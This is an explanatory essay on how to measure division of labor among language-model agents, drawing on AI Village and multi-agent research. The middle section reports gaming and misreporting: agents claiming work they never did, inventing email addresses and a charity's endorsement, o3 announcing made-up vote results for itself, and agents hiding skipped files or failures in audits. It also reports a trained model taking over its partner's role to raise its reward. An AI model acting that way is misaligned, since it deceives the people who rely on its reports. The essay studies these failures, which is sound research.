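A few agents took on work outside their assigned goals. GPT-6.1 Sol, which arrived without a goal, was a rigorous reviewer before it took up weather forecasting. Fable 5, which was assigned to make a profit from merchandise, carried messages for a human observer who could read the chat but not post in it. Nobody assigned these roles, but the agents had no common task, so the roles were not a division of labor toward a shared goal.

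In November the agents again worked on a shared project, this time to map the AI agents operating across the internet. According to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the agent of that name began as the project's proofreader and then found many new entries, filing 20 rounds of discoveries from Moltbook, a social network for agents. It already had experience checking claims, having spent September on a paper that compared agents' accounts of their work with the logs.

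By November 24, Fable 5.1's memory file read like the notes of someone in an organization with settled jobs. In it, the agent called Moltbook a "lane" and reminded itself to stay out of a dispute that belonged to others. Before making certain repairs, it was to wait for a ruling from "Fable", presumably Fable 5, which opened and closed each working day. It would start its next round of searching only if Fable named it.

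Another agent, Fable, was apparently assigning at least some of the work. It is unclear from the profile whether the agents or staff put Fable in charge. If the agents did, the group produced a manager as well as specialists, but if staff did, the project began with an assigned role and the specialization below it was only partly spontaneous.

AI Digest counts how often agents direct one another. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked near the top, directing others about 0.3 times an hour more than they directed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked last, with others directing it 0.5 times an hour more than it directed them. Opus 4.8's high rank may be largely due to its assigned goal from July to November, which was to help all the other agents achieve theirs.

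### Could the same agents have divided the work differently?

One run of each campaign is not enough to tell why an agent took on a particular role. Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof, not a controlled experiment, and adds that each model has only one instance with one accumulated memory. If o3 looked for venues, the reason could be the model, its notes, the jobs other agents had already taken, or chance. For four months, two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds, but Binksmith compares only their competence, which was about the same. Staff have also kept steering the agents, typically with one to four messages a week after the one that sets the goal.

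AI Digest has also run a few Village goals with a single agent. Tekofsky reports that the lone agent was typically about as effective as the whole group, which suggests that dividing the work gained the group little, at least on those goals. To learn where the roles came from, one would also need to know what o3 did first when it had the event to itself, and whether it still looked for a venue when no other agent had started on the story.

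The closest AI Digest has come to such a test was a contest with a different kind of goal, completing as many games as possible in a week. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them. When AI Digest repeated the contest without letting agents share this information, each agent stuck with the first game it had landed on. Knowing about the others made these agents more alike, whereas in Project Sid villagers resembled one another when they lacked social awareness. Incentives may explain the difference, because contestants benefit from copying a winner, while a village that already has enough farmers gains little from another one.

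## How can division of labor be measured?

Any claim that the agents in one group are more alike than those in another needs some measure of likeness. Most such measures start from a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Suppose the three fundraising agents take ten actions each:

| | Page | Posts | Email | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
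| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

Each agent has a main job and does a little of the other two.

### From counts to an index

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable something is. If p(t) is the share of all actions that went to task t, the entropy of the tasks is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

Baez (2015), in *Information and Entropy in Biological Systems*, explains entropy as the amount we learn by finding out which value occurred. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. Each task in the table accounts for a third of the actions, so H(T) is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, the maximum for three tasks.

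That number describes the group's total output and ignores who produced it. If every agent had split its time evenly among the page, the posts and the emails, the task entropy would still be 1.585 bits. We need to know how much easier it becomes to guess the task once we know which agent acted. Agent 1's own actions have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.922 bits, and the other two agents have the same. Learning the agent's name therefore lowers the uncertainty from 1.585 bits to 0.922. The difference, about 0.66 bits, is the mutual information between agents and tasks:

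$$I(A;T) = H(T) - H(T\mid A) = \sum_{a,t} p(a,t)\log_2\frac{p(a,t)}{p(a)\,p(t)}$$

The form on the right compares each cell with the value it would have if agents and tasks were unrelated. Agent 1 worked on the page 8 times, while the expected value is about 3.3. If all three agents spread their work evenly, every cell matches its expected value and the mutual information is zero.

Gorelick and Bertram (2010), in *Multi-Way Multi-Group Segregation and Diversity Indices*, use university departments to illustrate the symmetry of mutual information. If departments are highly segregated by sex, knowing that someone teaches physics helps you guess their sex, and knowing their sex helps you guess their department.

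The maximum mutual information between agents and tasks depends on the number of each, so researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Gorelick and colleagues introduced this approach to the study of division of labor in 2004, in *Normalized mutual entropy in biology*. Researchers now use at least three divisors: the entropy of the tasks, the entropy of the agents, and the geometric mean of the two. The entropy of the agents, H(A), measures how evenly they share the total work.

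| Group | I / H(T) | I / H(A) | I / √(H(T)·H(A)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three agents above | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Three agents who each spread their work evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two agents only email, two only post | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Two agents, each with two tasks of its own | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Three agents all email | undefined | 0 | undefined |

The third and fourth rows show what the first two ratios measure. When every agent sticks to one task, knowing the agent is enough to know the task, so I equals H(T) and the first ratio is 1. This ratio measures how specialized the agents are. The second ratio reaches 1 when each task is done by only one agent, so it measures how exclusive the tasks are. Studies use different names for these ratios. The index that *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* labels "individual predicts task"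 is called DOL_ind in a study of bumblebees, so checking the divisor is safer than relying on the name.

The agents in the last row are perfectly specialized, but they all do the same task. That leaves nothing to predict, so the first ratio becomes zero divided by zero. This also happens with real data. For *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, Ramesh and Taborsky (2026) filmed eleven groups of cichlid fish that could dig sand out of a shelter or drive off an egg predator. They used the geometric mean, but could not compute the index for two of the groups because in each trial the fish did one task or neither.

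The maximum exclusivity score is also low in large groups. Thirty villagers spread evenly over six jobs could never score above 0.53 on I/H(A), however strictly they kept to their jobs. Ecologists studying pollinators and plants met the same problem. The H₂′ index, from *Measuring specialization in species interaction networks*, compares the mutual information with the maximum the table's row and column totals allow, so the thirty villagers would score 1 if they kept strictly to their jobs. *Data from: Division of labor as a bipartite network* (2017) applies H₂′ to insect colonies and a related index, d′, to single workers.

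### What happens when roles change over time?

The entropy of the role labels on a single day can't distinguish the rotating group from the lasting split described earlier. In both groups, one agent has each job on Monday and again on Tuesday, so the entropy is 1.585 bits on both days, whether or not the agents swapped jobs overnight. Project Sid's entropies have the same limit, so the claim that villagers kept their roles needs separate evidence.

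Mutual information has the same problem if we compute it one day at a time, since both groups would score a perfect 1 every day. If we pool the three days, the group with lasting roles still scores 1, but the rotating group scores 0. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance*, the bumblebee study, computes its index both ways. A high daily score with a low pooled score would indicate that agents divide each day's work but have no lasting roles.

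Adding the day as a third dimension of the table keeps information that is lost when days are pooled. In the rotating group, neither the agent nor the day alone helps predict the task, but together they determine it exactly. Gorelick and Bertram construct a similar case, in which the sciences employ only majority men and minority women, and the humanities only minority men and majority women. If the departments are merged, sex and race look unrelated. They recommend averaging the association found in the full table with the associations that remain after merging one or more dimensions. For agents, it may be more informative to report these separately, since an average could hide whether the roles lasted.

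Another approach is to score persistence against chance, as in the insect simulations mentioned earlier. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* gives a formula for two tasks:

$$D = \frac{\bar q}{p_1^2 + p_2^2} - 1$$

Here q̄ is the average probability that a worker repeats its previous task, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all work that go to the two tasks. The maximum score is 1 only if the two tasks are equally common. With a 90/10 split, the probability of repeating a task by chance (the chance level) is 0.82, so workers that never switch would score 0.22. With three equally common tasks, they would score 2. Subtracting the chance level from q̄ and dividing the result by 1 minus the chance level keeps the maximum at 1.

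Persistence scores also depend on the length of a time step. Suppose an agent spends ten actions on the page, then ten on posts, then ten on emails. It repeats its previous task in 27 out of 29 cases and scores about 0.9 on the rescaled version, even though it divided its actions equally among the three tasks. This would be a serious problem in the AI Village, where a single email can take many clicks. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* avoids part of the problem by counting only the moments when an individual has to choose between continuing and switching. For language-model agents, the start of a session would be a sensible moment to count.

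The simulations use four measures because one number can hardly capture both how consistent individuals are and how much they differ from one another. The four measures gave similar results in the main scenarios.

The order of actions can also show whether individuals follow one another. Ramesh and Taborsky found 169 cases in which a fish began a task within five seconds after a fish of another size class had finished a burst of work. The second fish did the same task as the first in 82% of these cases. This looks like copying rather than filling gaps, although 50% is too low a baseline for chance, because most followers would match anyway if their group mostly dug during a trial. Ramesh and Taborsky consider such a group-wide preference less likely because the fish did so little of either task.

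### Comparing one agent's profile with another's

Some studies skip the whole-group table and compare agents in pairs. Cosine similarity treats each agent's row as an arrow and measures the angle between two of them:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2}}$$

Two agents score 1 if they have the same mix of tasks, even if one did ten times as much work, and 0 if they have no task in common. Any two agents in the worked table score 17/66, or 0.26. El Kandoussi averaged such scores to compare conversations among groups of language models.

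Jensen-Shannon divergence measures difference instead of similarity. For agents whose shares of time are P and Q, it is the entropy of their average profile minus the average of their entropies:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(H(P)+H(Q)\bigr)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two agents' profiles runs from 0 bits when they are identical to 1 bit when they have no overlap. It is 0.45 bits for any pair in the worked table. When extended to three equally active agents, it gives 0.66 bits, the same as the mutual information.

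Both measures can miss a division of labor when agents spend most of their actions on the same routine. Suppose three agents each spend 90% of their actions reading chat and the other 10% on a campaign, where one works only on the page, one on posts and one on emails. They have fully divided the campaign work, but between any two agents the cosine is 0.99 and the divergence is only 0.1 bits. If we exclude chat, the cosine falls to 0 and the divergence rises to 1 bit. Altera's normalization of Minecraft actions carries the opposite risk of making small differences look large.

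A difference between agents' profiles does not show what caused it. Akin, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, report a divergence of about 0.85 between two agents that assembled devices together, and describe it as a robust division of labor. But they had assigned the agents the roles of Planner and Builder, and the Planner could not manipulate objects, so almost any pair that performed these roles would have had a high score.

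Doing more work than others is different from doing different work. In the cichlids, Ramesh and Taborsky measured specialization by how close each size class came to the group average. By this measure, helpers were generalists, while breeding females seemed moderately specialized in digging. But the formula uses each class's share of all the digging and all the defense, so a class that did 80% of both would look far from average despite having no specialty. The breeding females did the most work overall, so their score may partly reflect how much they worked. The bumblebee study measures how unevenly workers shared the foraging separately from specialization, using a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The same distinction matters for the AI Village's charity campaign, where one capable agent did much of what the others attempted.

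### How much would chance produce?

Mutual information calculated from a small sample is almost always too high. It can't be negative, so any accidental unevenness in the table pushes it up. For a table with r agents, c tasks and N independent actions, agents that choose entirely at random will show on average about

$$\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

This is roughly 0.1 bits with 30 actions in a three-by-three table, and would be 0.01 bits with 300 actions. A larger group needs more data per agent. Thirty villagers with six possible jobs and ten recorded actions each would show well over 0.3 bits even if they all picked jobs at random.

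A shuffling test, also known as a permutation test, estimates how much of an observed score chance could explain:

1. List every action with its agent and its task.
2. Shuffle the agents' names among the actions. Each agent keeps its number of actions and each task keeps its total, but any link between them is now accidental.
3. Compute the mutual information of the shuffled table.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and compare the real score with the shuffled ones.

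For the worked table, the shuffled scores average roughly 0.1 bits, and about one in twenty exceeds 0.25 bits. Fewer than one in 10,000 reaches the real score of 0.66 bits, so chance is a poor explanation for the differences between these agents.

We can also use the average of the shuffled scores to correct the index. Subtracting it from both the mutual information and its maximum lowers the worked example from 0.42 to about 0.38. *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) describes a correction of this kind by Vinh and colleagues but argues for a different one. The guide in Quantargo's *bipartite package* recommends comparing networks with randomized tables whenever they differ in size or in how thoroughly researchers sampled them. Two groups of agents nearly always differ in at least one of these ways.

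#### Shuffling the right thing

The test assumes that actions are independent, but those of language-model agents usually aren't. Suppose three agents each pick one of three jobs at random and spend ten actions on it. As in the earlier example, they will all pick different jobs two times in nine. Shuffling single actions would reproduce that division only about once in a trillion tries, because it treats the thirty actions as separate decisions when the agents made only three.

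The unit we shuffle should be close to one decision. Ramesh and Taborsky faced the same issue with fish that bit or dug many times in quick succession. They looked at how soon a fish repeated a task and combined repetitions less than about ten seconds apart into a single bout. For agents, a natural unit might be one email from draft to sending, or a whole session if the agent plans its day at the start.

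To test whether roles last, we use a different shuffle that keeps each day's division of work and changes only which agent did which job that day. If three agents keep the same roles for three days, this shuffle reproduces that pattern by chance once in 36 tries on average. That is suggestive, but it is far weaker evidence than thousands of logged clicks would seem to offer. More days or more runs would help.

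Passing either test rules out luck and nothing else. Agents with different base models, prompts or tools would pass too.

### Who decides what counts as a task?

All of these numbers depend on how the table's columns are defined. If we merge the page and the posts into "publicity", agents 1 and 2 become indistinguishable, and the mutual information falls from 0.66 bits to 0.37. Merging columns can never raise it, but splitting them can make agents look specialized when they all do the same kind of work. For example, if three agents all email donors, but each works through its own third of the list, a table with one column per donor shows perfect specialization. With categories as fine as the 5,006 role names that Dochkina's agents invented, many columns would hold very few actions, and almost any group would look specialized.

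Researchers must also choose what each row represents. Ramesh and Taborsky could tell their fish apart only by size, so two specialists of the same size could have looked like one generalist. Pooling data from several agents that run on the same base model could cause the same error.

It is hard to choose columns from an agent's raw log, because the clicks, keystrokes and messages in it look much the same in fundraising and event planning. Someone has to read the log and decide what the agent was doing, and increasingly a language model does this. In one of the more careful examples, El Kandoussi tried out categories on about 35 pilot runs, then froze them and left those runs out of the results. This prevents a researcher from choosing whichever categories make the agents look most different. Two models from different companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each labeled all 13,786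 messages, and a label counted only if both assigned it.

Cohen's kappa measures how well two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. The two models averaged 0.78. A person who coded 609 of the messages averaged 0.73 with Gemini, though only 0.56 on whether a message commented on the conversation itself.

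The human check also caught a coding mistake, which agreement between two models would not reveal if both made it. The coding had counted messages addressed to the whole group as attempts to cover for a crashed agent, simply because they included its name. El Kandoussi filtered out these messages, which would otherwise have made agents that often addressed everyone appear to be filling in for the crashed one.

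Even accurate labels may describe how a model talks rather than what work it does. One of El Kandoussi's five main categories is a message of under 15 words without substantive content, and another is naming at least two specific technologies. A model that usually writes short replies will have a distinctive profile on these measures whatever job it does. The profiles are reasonable evidence that the models talk differently, but a study of division of labor would need categories for tasks.

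Random coding errors make agents look less specialized than they are. Three perfect specialists would produce exactly the worked table, with its index of 0.42, if the coder mislabeled one action in five and spread the mistakes evenly. Errors that depend on the agent can make it look more specialized. For example, a coder who has read that agent 2 is the publicist may code its ambiguous messages as publicity. Hiding the agents' names and coding actions in random order should reduce this bias, although a coder will still recognize an agent that keeps introducing itself as the publicist.

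## Do agents do the jobs they say they have?

An agent that repeatedly calls itself the publicist may do very little publicity. In El Kandoussi's group chats, agents gave one another deadlines, such as finishing a payment system by Thursday, and one confirmed it was free for a progress meeting every Friday at 2 p.m. The agents were only exchanging messages, so neither the payment system nor the meetings existed.

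Agents with tools can do real work, but the roles they declare can still differ from the roles they perform. An agent may announce a job and not do it, do a job it never claimed, or report work that didn't happen. In the AI Village, o3 may not have done the venue search it announced, depending on whether one counts emails or time.

### Two measures of a claimed role

Suppose four fundraising agents take ten actions each, and agent 1 has told the others that it is the outreach lead:

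| Agent | Claimed role | Outreach actions | Share of its own actions | Share of the group's outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outreach lead | 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | None | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | Donation page | 2 | 20% | 17% |
| 4 | Social media posts | 1 | 10% | 8% |

The two percentages for agent 1 measure different things, which we can call fit and coverage:

$$\text{fit} = \frac{n_r}{n} = \frac{3}{10} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{n_r}{N_r} = \frac{3}{12}$$

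Here n_r is the number of the agent's actions that belong to its claimed role, n is its total number of actions, and N_r is the number of actions of that kind in the whole group. Either measure can mislead on its own. An agent that sends one email and then pauses for the day has a fit of 100%. An agent that takes 200 actions could have a coverage of 100% by doing all twelve pieces of outreach, even though they make up only 6% of its actions.

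Both numbers should also be compared with a baseline. Outreach makes up 12 of the group's 40 actions, or 30%, and agent 1 takes a quarter of all actions. With no role, it would be expected to take 3 outreach actions, which is exactly how many it takes. Agent 2 specializes in outreach, though it never claimed that role.

To get these numbers, one coder reads the chat, plans and memory files and records which agent claimed which role, and when. A second coder, who hasn't seen the claims, labels the logged actions. Only actions after the claim should count, because otherwise an agent that announces a job it has just finished would seem to have followed through on its claim.

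Agents' reports of finished work need a separate check. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes a scheme in which the coder looks for a tool call that supports each of the agent's claims, then marks the claim as verified or fabricated. The scheme also distinguishes agents that skipped a planned step from those that did it with a different tool. This distinction is useful for studying roles because a publicist that planned to post on Twitter but posted on Reddit is still doing publicity.

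Asking agents who did what is not a reliable way to find out. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a study of agents making decisions in pairs, found that how the agents assigned responsibility had little to do with how they had behaved. Logs can also be wrong. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a bug in AutoGen, a popular framework for building agent teams, that stored some messages under the wrong role.

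Claims to be the leader are the hardest to check against behavior, because a leader's work consists largely of sending messages. If every message from a self-declared leader counts as leading, its actions will match its claimed role close to 100% of the time, whatever it writes. A better measure would be how often the other agents did what it asked.

### Invented work in the AI Village

Nobody seems to have published both measures for agents that chose their own roles. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) comes closest, comparing case by case what its agents said with what they had done.

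While running an online store, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up landing pages on Instagram and Google. A fan pointed out that none of this had happened. Anyone who relied on Sonnet's reports would have mistakenly recorded that it was doing a lot of marketing.

Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, but they had made up most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached a person. Outreach clearly took up a large part of these agents' time but was a much smaller part of what they accomplished, and a coder who counts attempts will miss that difference.

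Most of the emails also contained false claims, some of which began as one agent's report to the others. The charity Heifer International had declined to use a tool the agents had built to help people find benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported this to the group but falsely added that Heifer had validated the tool. Dozens of emails later, Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying it globally, even though Opus had received a rejection of its own and recorded it in its memory file. Sonnet 4.5 also told another charity that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, which hid the fact that another agent, o3, had done the testing.

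An agent can take over another agent's task by mistake. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 told the group one morning about a reader's question on its blog. Twelve minutes later, Sonnet 4.5 announced it would answer the question on its own blog and said it had mentioned the question earlier. Sonnet couldn't find the comment and soon reported the discrepancy as its fourth "false completion".

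o3 is a more complicated case, because it did some of what it claimed. After it made itself ops lead of the 2025 event, people in the chat called for a public vote on its leadership, and o3 announced made-up results in its own favor. Sonnet 3.7 checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, which then gave up the position. In a later goal, where agents were supposed to work through benchmark tasks, o3 put itself in charge of the tracking document and logged everyone's progress instead of doing the tasks. As a record-keeper it would probably score well on both fit and coverage. The trouble was that the group had been asked for something else.

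Tekofsky found no sign in o3's reasoning that it intended to lie. When agents with empty memories had to open a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and invented a handle and password as placeholders. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky suggests that o3 tends to forget that it made such data up and then treats it as real. An agent could come to treat a claimed role as real in the same way, since an agent that rereads its note "I am handling venues" a week later can't tell from the note whether it has contacted any.

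The Village's prompt now includes an instruction to do things instead of pretending to, and Tekofsky says this helped, so the older cases are a poor guide to how newer agents behave. They are also selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how common false reports are.

### How often do agents depart from an assigned job?

Most measurements of how often agents do their stated jobs come from experiments in which researchers assigned the job. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents on twelve base models to review every file in a collection, for example as a security audit, and compared the final reports with the agents' tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. In 80.4% of those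 runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Earlier work had mostly put obstacles in the agents' way. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), for instance, interfered with the environments of 11 agents and found that all of them were prone to hiding failures or claiming operations they hadn't performed. Smyth and colleagues instead asked for reviews that were long but feasible.

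These agents did only part of the job they had been given. An agent that does nothing but review files has a fit of 100% even if it skips half of them and says it read them all, so false reports have to be counted separately. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

When Smyth and colleagues required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents, the agents covered more files, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete were also misleading. One reason may be that the agent writing the report relies on what its subagents report. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

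Plans are a weaker kind of declaration, and agents often depart from them too. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had single agents write a plan and then carry out a task such as fixing software or using a website. Agents completed all the checkable steps in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On one web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39% of plans with four or five steps, but only 6% of plans with more than ten.

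An agent can fail this test on most of its plans and still do most of what it said it would. If it carried out each step 80% of the time, it would complete a five-step plan in 33% of cases and an eleven-step plan in 9%, which is not far from what DeepSeek-V4 did. An agent may also have good reason to drop a step if it learns something along the way.

Studies of teams with assigned roles come closest to measuring how well agents' work fits their roles. A role given in a prompt can fade. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, tested teams of ten or twelve agents with roles such as planner, retriever and verifier. When the agents had only role prompts to guide them, a judge found that 64% to 73% of their turns fit the assigned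 role. Mixed teams of ten scored about three points lower than homogeneous ones.

It is hard to know how good 73% is. A single agent that did all the work scored 62% to 68%, so the judge may have accepted quite generic behavior as fitting a role. Maliha and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.76 between agents leaving their own role and moving into another agent's. This may be partly built into the measure. With nine or more other roles covering planning, retrieval, checking and execution, most of what an agent could do outside its own role would resemble another agent's.

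*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller number. It classified the failures in 1,642 logged runs of seven agent frameworks, and only 1.5% of those failures were agents disobeying their roles. In one example, the chief product officer in a simulated software company ended a discussion without the chief executive. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action made up 13.2% of the failures.

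The two studies are compatible because one counts turns and the other counts failures. A verifier that drafts a good plan has left its role without causing a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) offers a separate classification for agents with private contexts. One of its categories is asserted capability, which would presumably include o3's insistence that it had a phone. The closest match in Cemri and colleagues' scheme is the mismatch between reasoning and action.

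Leaving a role can even improve a team's results. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a model to split hard questions into simpler ones, which a much smaller model then answered. The training rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the share of sub-questions that already contained the answer also rose, from 14% to 60%, because the first model had learned to do its partner's job. When the researchers penalized it for leaving its role, 86% of the accuracy gain disappeared. Agents with frozen weights aren't trained this way while they work, but the experiment is still a good reason not to treat a team's success as evidence that its members did the jobs they were supposed to do.

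### Can a claim help if its author does little?

An agent's claim to a job can also affect which jobs the other agents take. If agent 1 says it will handle outreach, and the others therefore build the page and write the posts, the claim has divided the work even if agent 1 sends only three emails.

Some teams of coding agents depend on their members' announcements to divide the work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project in which sixteen agents wrote a compiler together without a manager. Before starting a task, an agent put a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software made the second one choose another. The file did not advance the task itself, but it kept the other fifteen agents from duplicating the work.

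The benefit depends on the claimed work getting done. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a similar system at the software company Cursor, where agents held their claims too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which an agent stops partway through a task, the board shows the task as in progress forever, and whoever needs the result keeps waiting.

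Designers can limit the damage by not relying on what agents say they are doing. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), a crashed agent's claim on a task expires after 120 seconds. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), the scaffold shows which agents are still running, and an agent that needs abandoned work builds it without waiting.

The other agents also have to take the claim seriously, and base models differ in whether they do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play games in which each agent planned privately, announced a move and then chose one. Llama 4 Maverick tended to adjust to the others' announcements, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as non-binding.

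How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude never did so in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but it did so 62% of the time in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. GPT-5.2 broke its word more often in the volunteer's dilemma as the rounds went on, and Shi and colleagues suggest that it had learned to leave the sacrifice to others who seemed willing to volunteer. Agents with a shared goal have less reason to mislead one another than players competing for points, so these rates probably overstate the problem for a fundraising team. But an unpopular chore could have much the same structure as the volunteer's dilemma.

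To find out whether a claim influenced the other agents, we would compare their work with and without it. In the example, agents 2, 3 and 4 took a total of nine outreach actions. If they had all trusted agent 1's claim and moved on to other tasks, agent 1's coverage would have risen from 25% to 100% without it sending any more emails, and the group's outreach would have fallen from twelve actions to three.

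## Why would agents with frozen weights gain from specializing?

If agent 1 claims outreach and the others leave it alone, the group avoids some duplicated work this week. But that doesn't explain why agent 1 should still be doing outreach next month, when any other agent could claim it just as easily. People usually stay in one job because they get better at it, and an agent with frozen weights can't get better in the same way.

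### The classical reasons

Adam Smith's 1776 chapter *Of the Division of Labor*, reprinted by Econlib, gives three reasons why dividing labor raises output. The first is practice. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, while boys who had never done any other work each made more than 2,300. The second is the time people lose between jobs, as when a weaver with a small farm walks from the loom to the field and then dawdles before starting. The third is invention, because someone who does one thing all day looks for easier ways to do it. For example, a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine wanted time to play, so he tied a string to the valve that made the engine work it.

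Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, built a model of the gain from practice. Their workers all start out identical, which suits copies of one base model. A team of n workers divides the tasks evenly, and each worker spends some time learning their own share. Output per worker, before coordination costs, is

$$B = A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta}$$

where H is general knowledge, A and γ are constants, and θ measures how much time spent learning a task improves performance on it. If θ is 0.5, each member of a team of four produces twice as much as a worker who does everything.

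Coordination costs limit the size of the team. Most pediatricians don't specialize in a single childhood disease, for example, because parents would have to take a sick child to several of them to find the right one. Becker and Murphy subtract a cost per worker, C(n), that rises with team size, so a team is the best size when another member would add as much to C as to B. With θ at 0.5 and AH^γ at 1, the best size is 25 workers if each member adds 0.1 to everyone's costs, but only 4 if each adds 0.25. They see a similar pattern in honeybees, whose smaller colonies have a less extensive division of labor by age.

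Frozen weights correspond to a θ of zero. An agent writes its thousandth email to a donor with the same parameters as its first, so B is the same for every team size. Becker and Murphy point out that in this case, the best team has one member if there is any coordination cost.

Smith's other two reasons still partly apply. An agent that switches tasks doesn't have to walk anywhere, but it may have to load new background into its context. It can also invent tools, such as a script that formats donor emails, but any agent with the file can run the script, including one that has never written to a donor. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) reports that storing plans from earlier tasks and reusing them on similar ones cut the cost of running agents by about half, and this saving doesn't require the same agent to do both tasks.

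### What can replace practice?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual engineering reasons for dividing work among agents, including finishing sooner by working in parallel and keeping each agent's context small. To work in parallel and avoid duplication, agents need to do different things at the same time, but they don't need to keep doing the same things later. The group that rotated through the page, the posts and the emails worked in parallel and avoided duplication without any lasting roles.

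Accounts and logins give an agent a better reason to stay in a role than its notes do, because it can send notes to a colleague in seconds. Unless agents share passwords, the account holder keeps advantages such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter following, which the others can't get through general ability alone.

Background that an agent has already loaded is an advantage too, and we can put numbers on it. Suppose the fundraising campaign has two strands, donor emails and the donation page, with ten tasks in each. A task takes 2,000 tokens, the pieces of text by which companies charge for the use of a model. Before starting on a strand, an agent must also read 8,000 tokens of background, such as earlier correspondence. The total is

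$$20 \times 2{,}000 + 8{,}000 \times (\text{number of times an agent loads a background})$$

Two specialists load one background each and together use 56,000 tokens. If two agents share both strands and each loads both backgrounds once, they use 72,000. If they reload background at every task, they use 200,000. With no background to load, all three arrangements use 40,000 tokens and specialists have no advantage.

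The specialists use 16,000 fewer tokens than agents that load both strands once. If they spend more than that discussing who should do what, they would have done better not to specialize. A single agent that did all twenty tasks would also use 56,000 tokens, so by this count the second specialist makes the work faster but doesn't reduce token use.

This count is too simple because the scaffold has to resend the context with every call. Companies reduce this cost with prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation when a prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached text at roughly one-tenth of the normal rate. The table assumes one call per task, and its last column assumes the cache always works, even between agents.

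| Arrangement | Each load and task counted once | Whole context read at every task | The same, with repeated text at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 56,000 | 380,000 | 88,400 |
| Two agents, both backgrounds loaded once | 72,000 | 540,000 | 104,400 |
| Two agents, fresh context and reload at every task | 200,000 | 200,000 | 70,400 |
| One agent does everything | 56,000 | 740,000 | 124,400 |

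In every column, specialists use less compute than agents that carry both backgrounds. But the agents that clear their context after each task, which looked wasteful at first, now use the least compute. They never reread old work, and it makes no difference which of them takes the next task. However, they also lose anything useful they learned from the last task.

Real caches work less well than this. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) found that caching lowered the cost of research agents by 41% to 80%, mostly because the agents had long instructions that never changed. Cached text expires after five minutes to a day, so returning to a strand of work after a weekend will usually cost full price.

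### Do agents switch roles for free?

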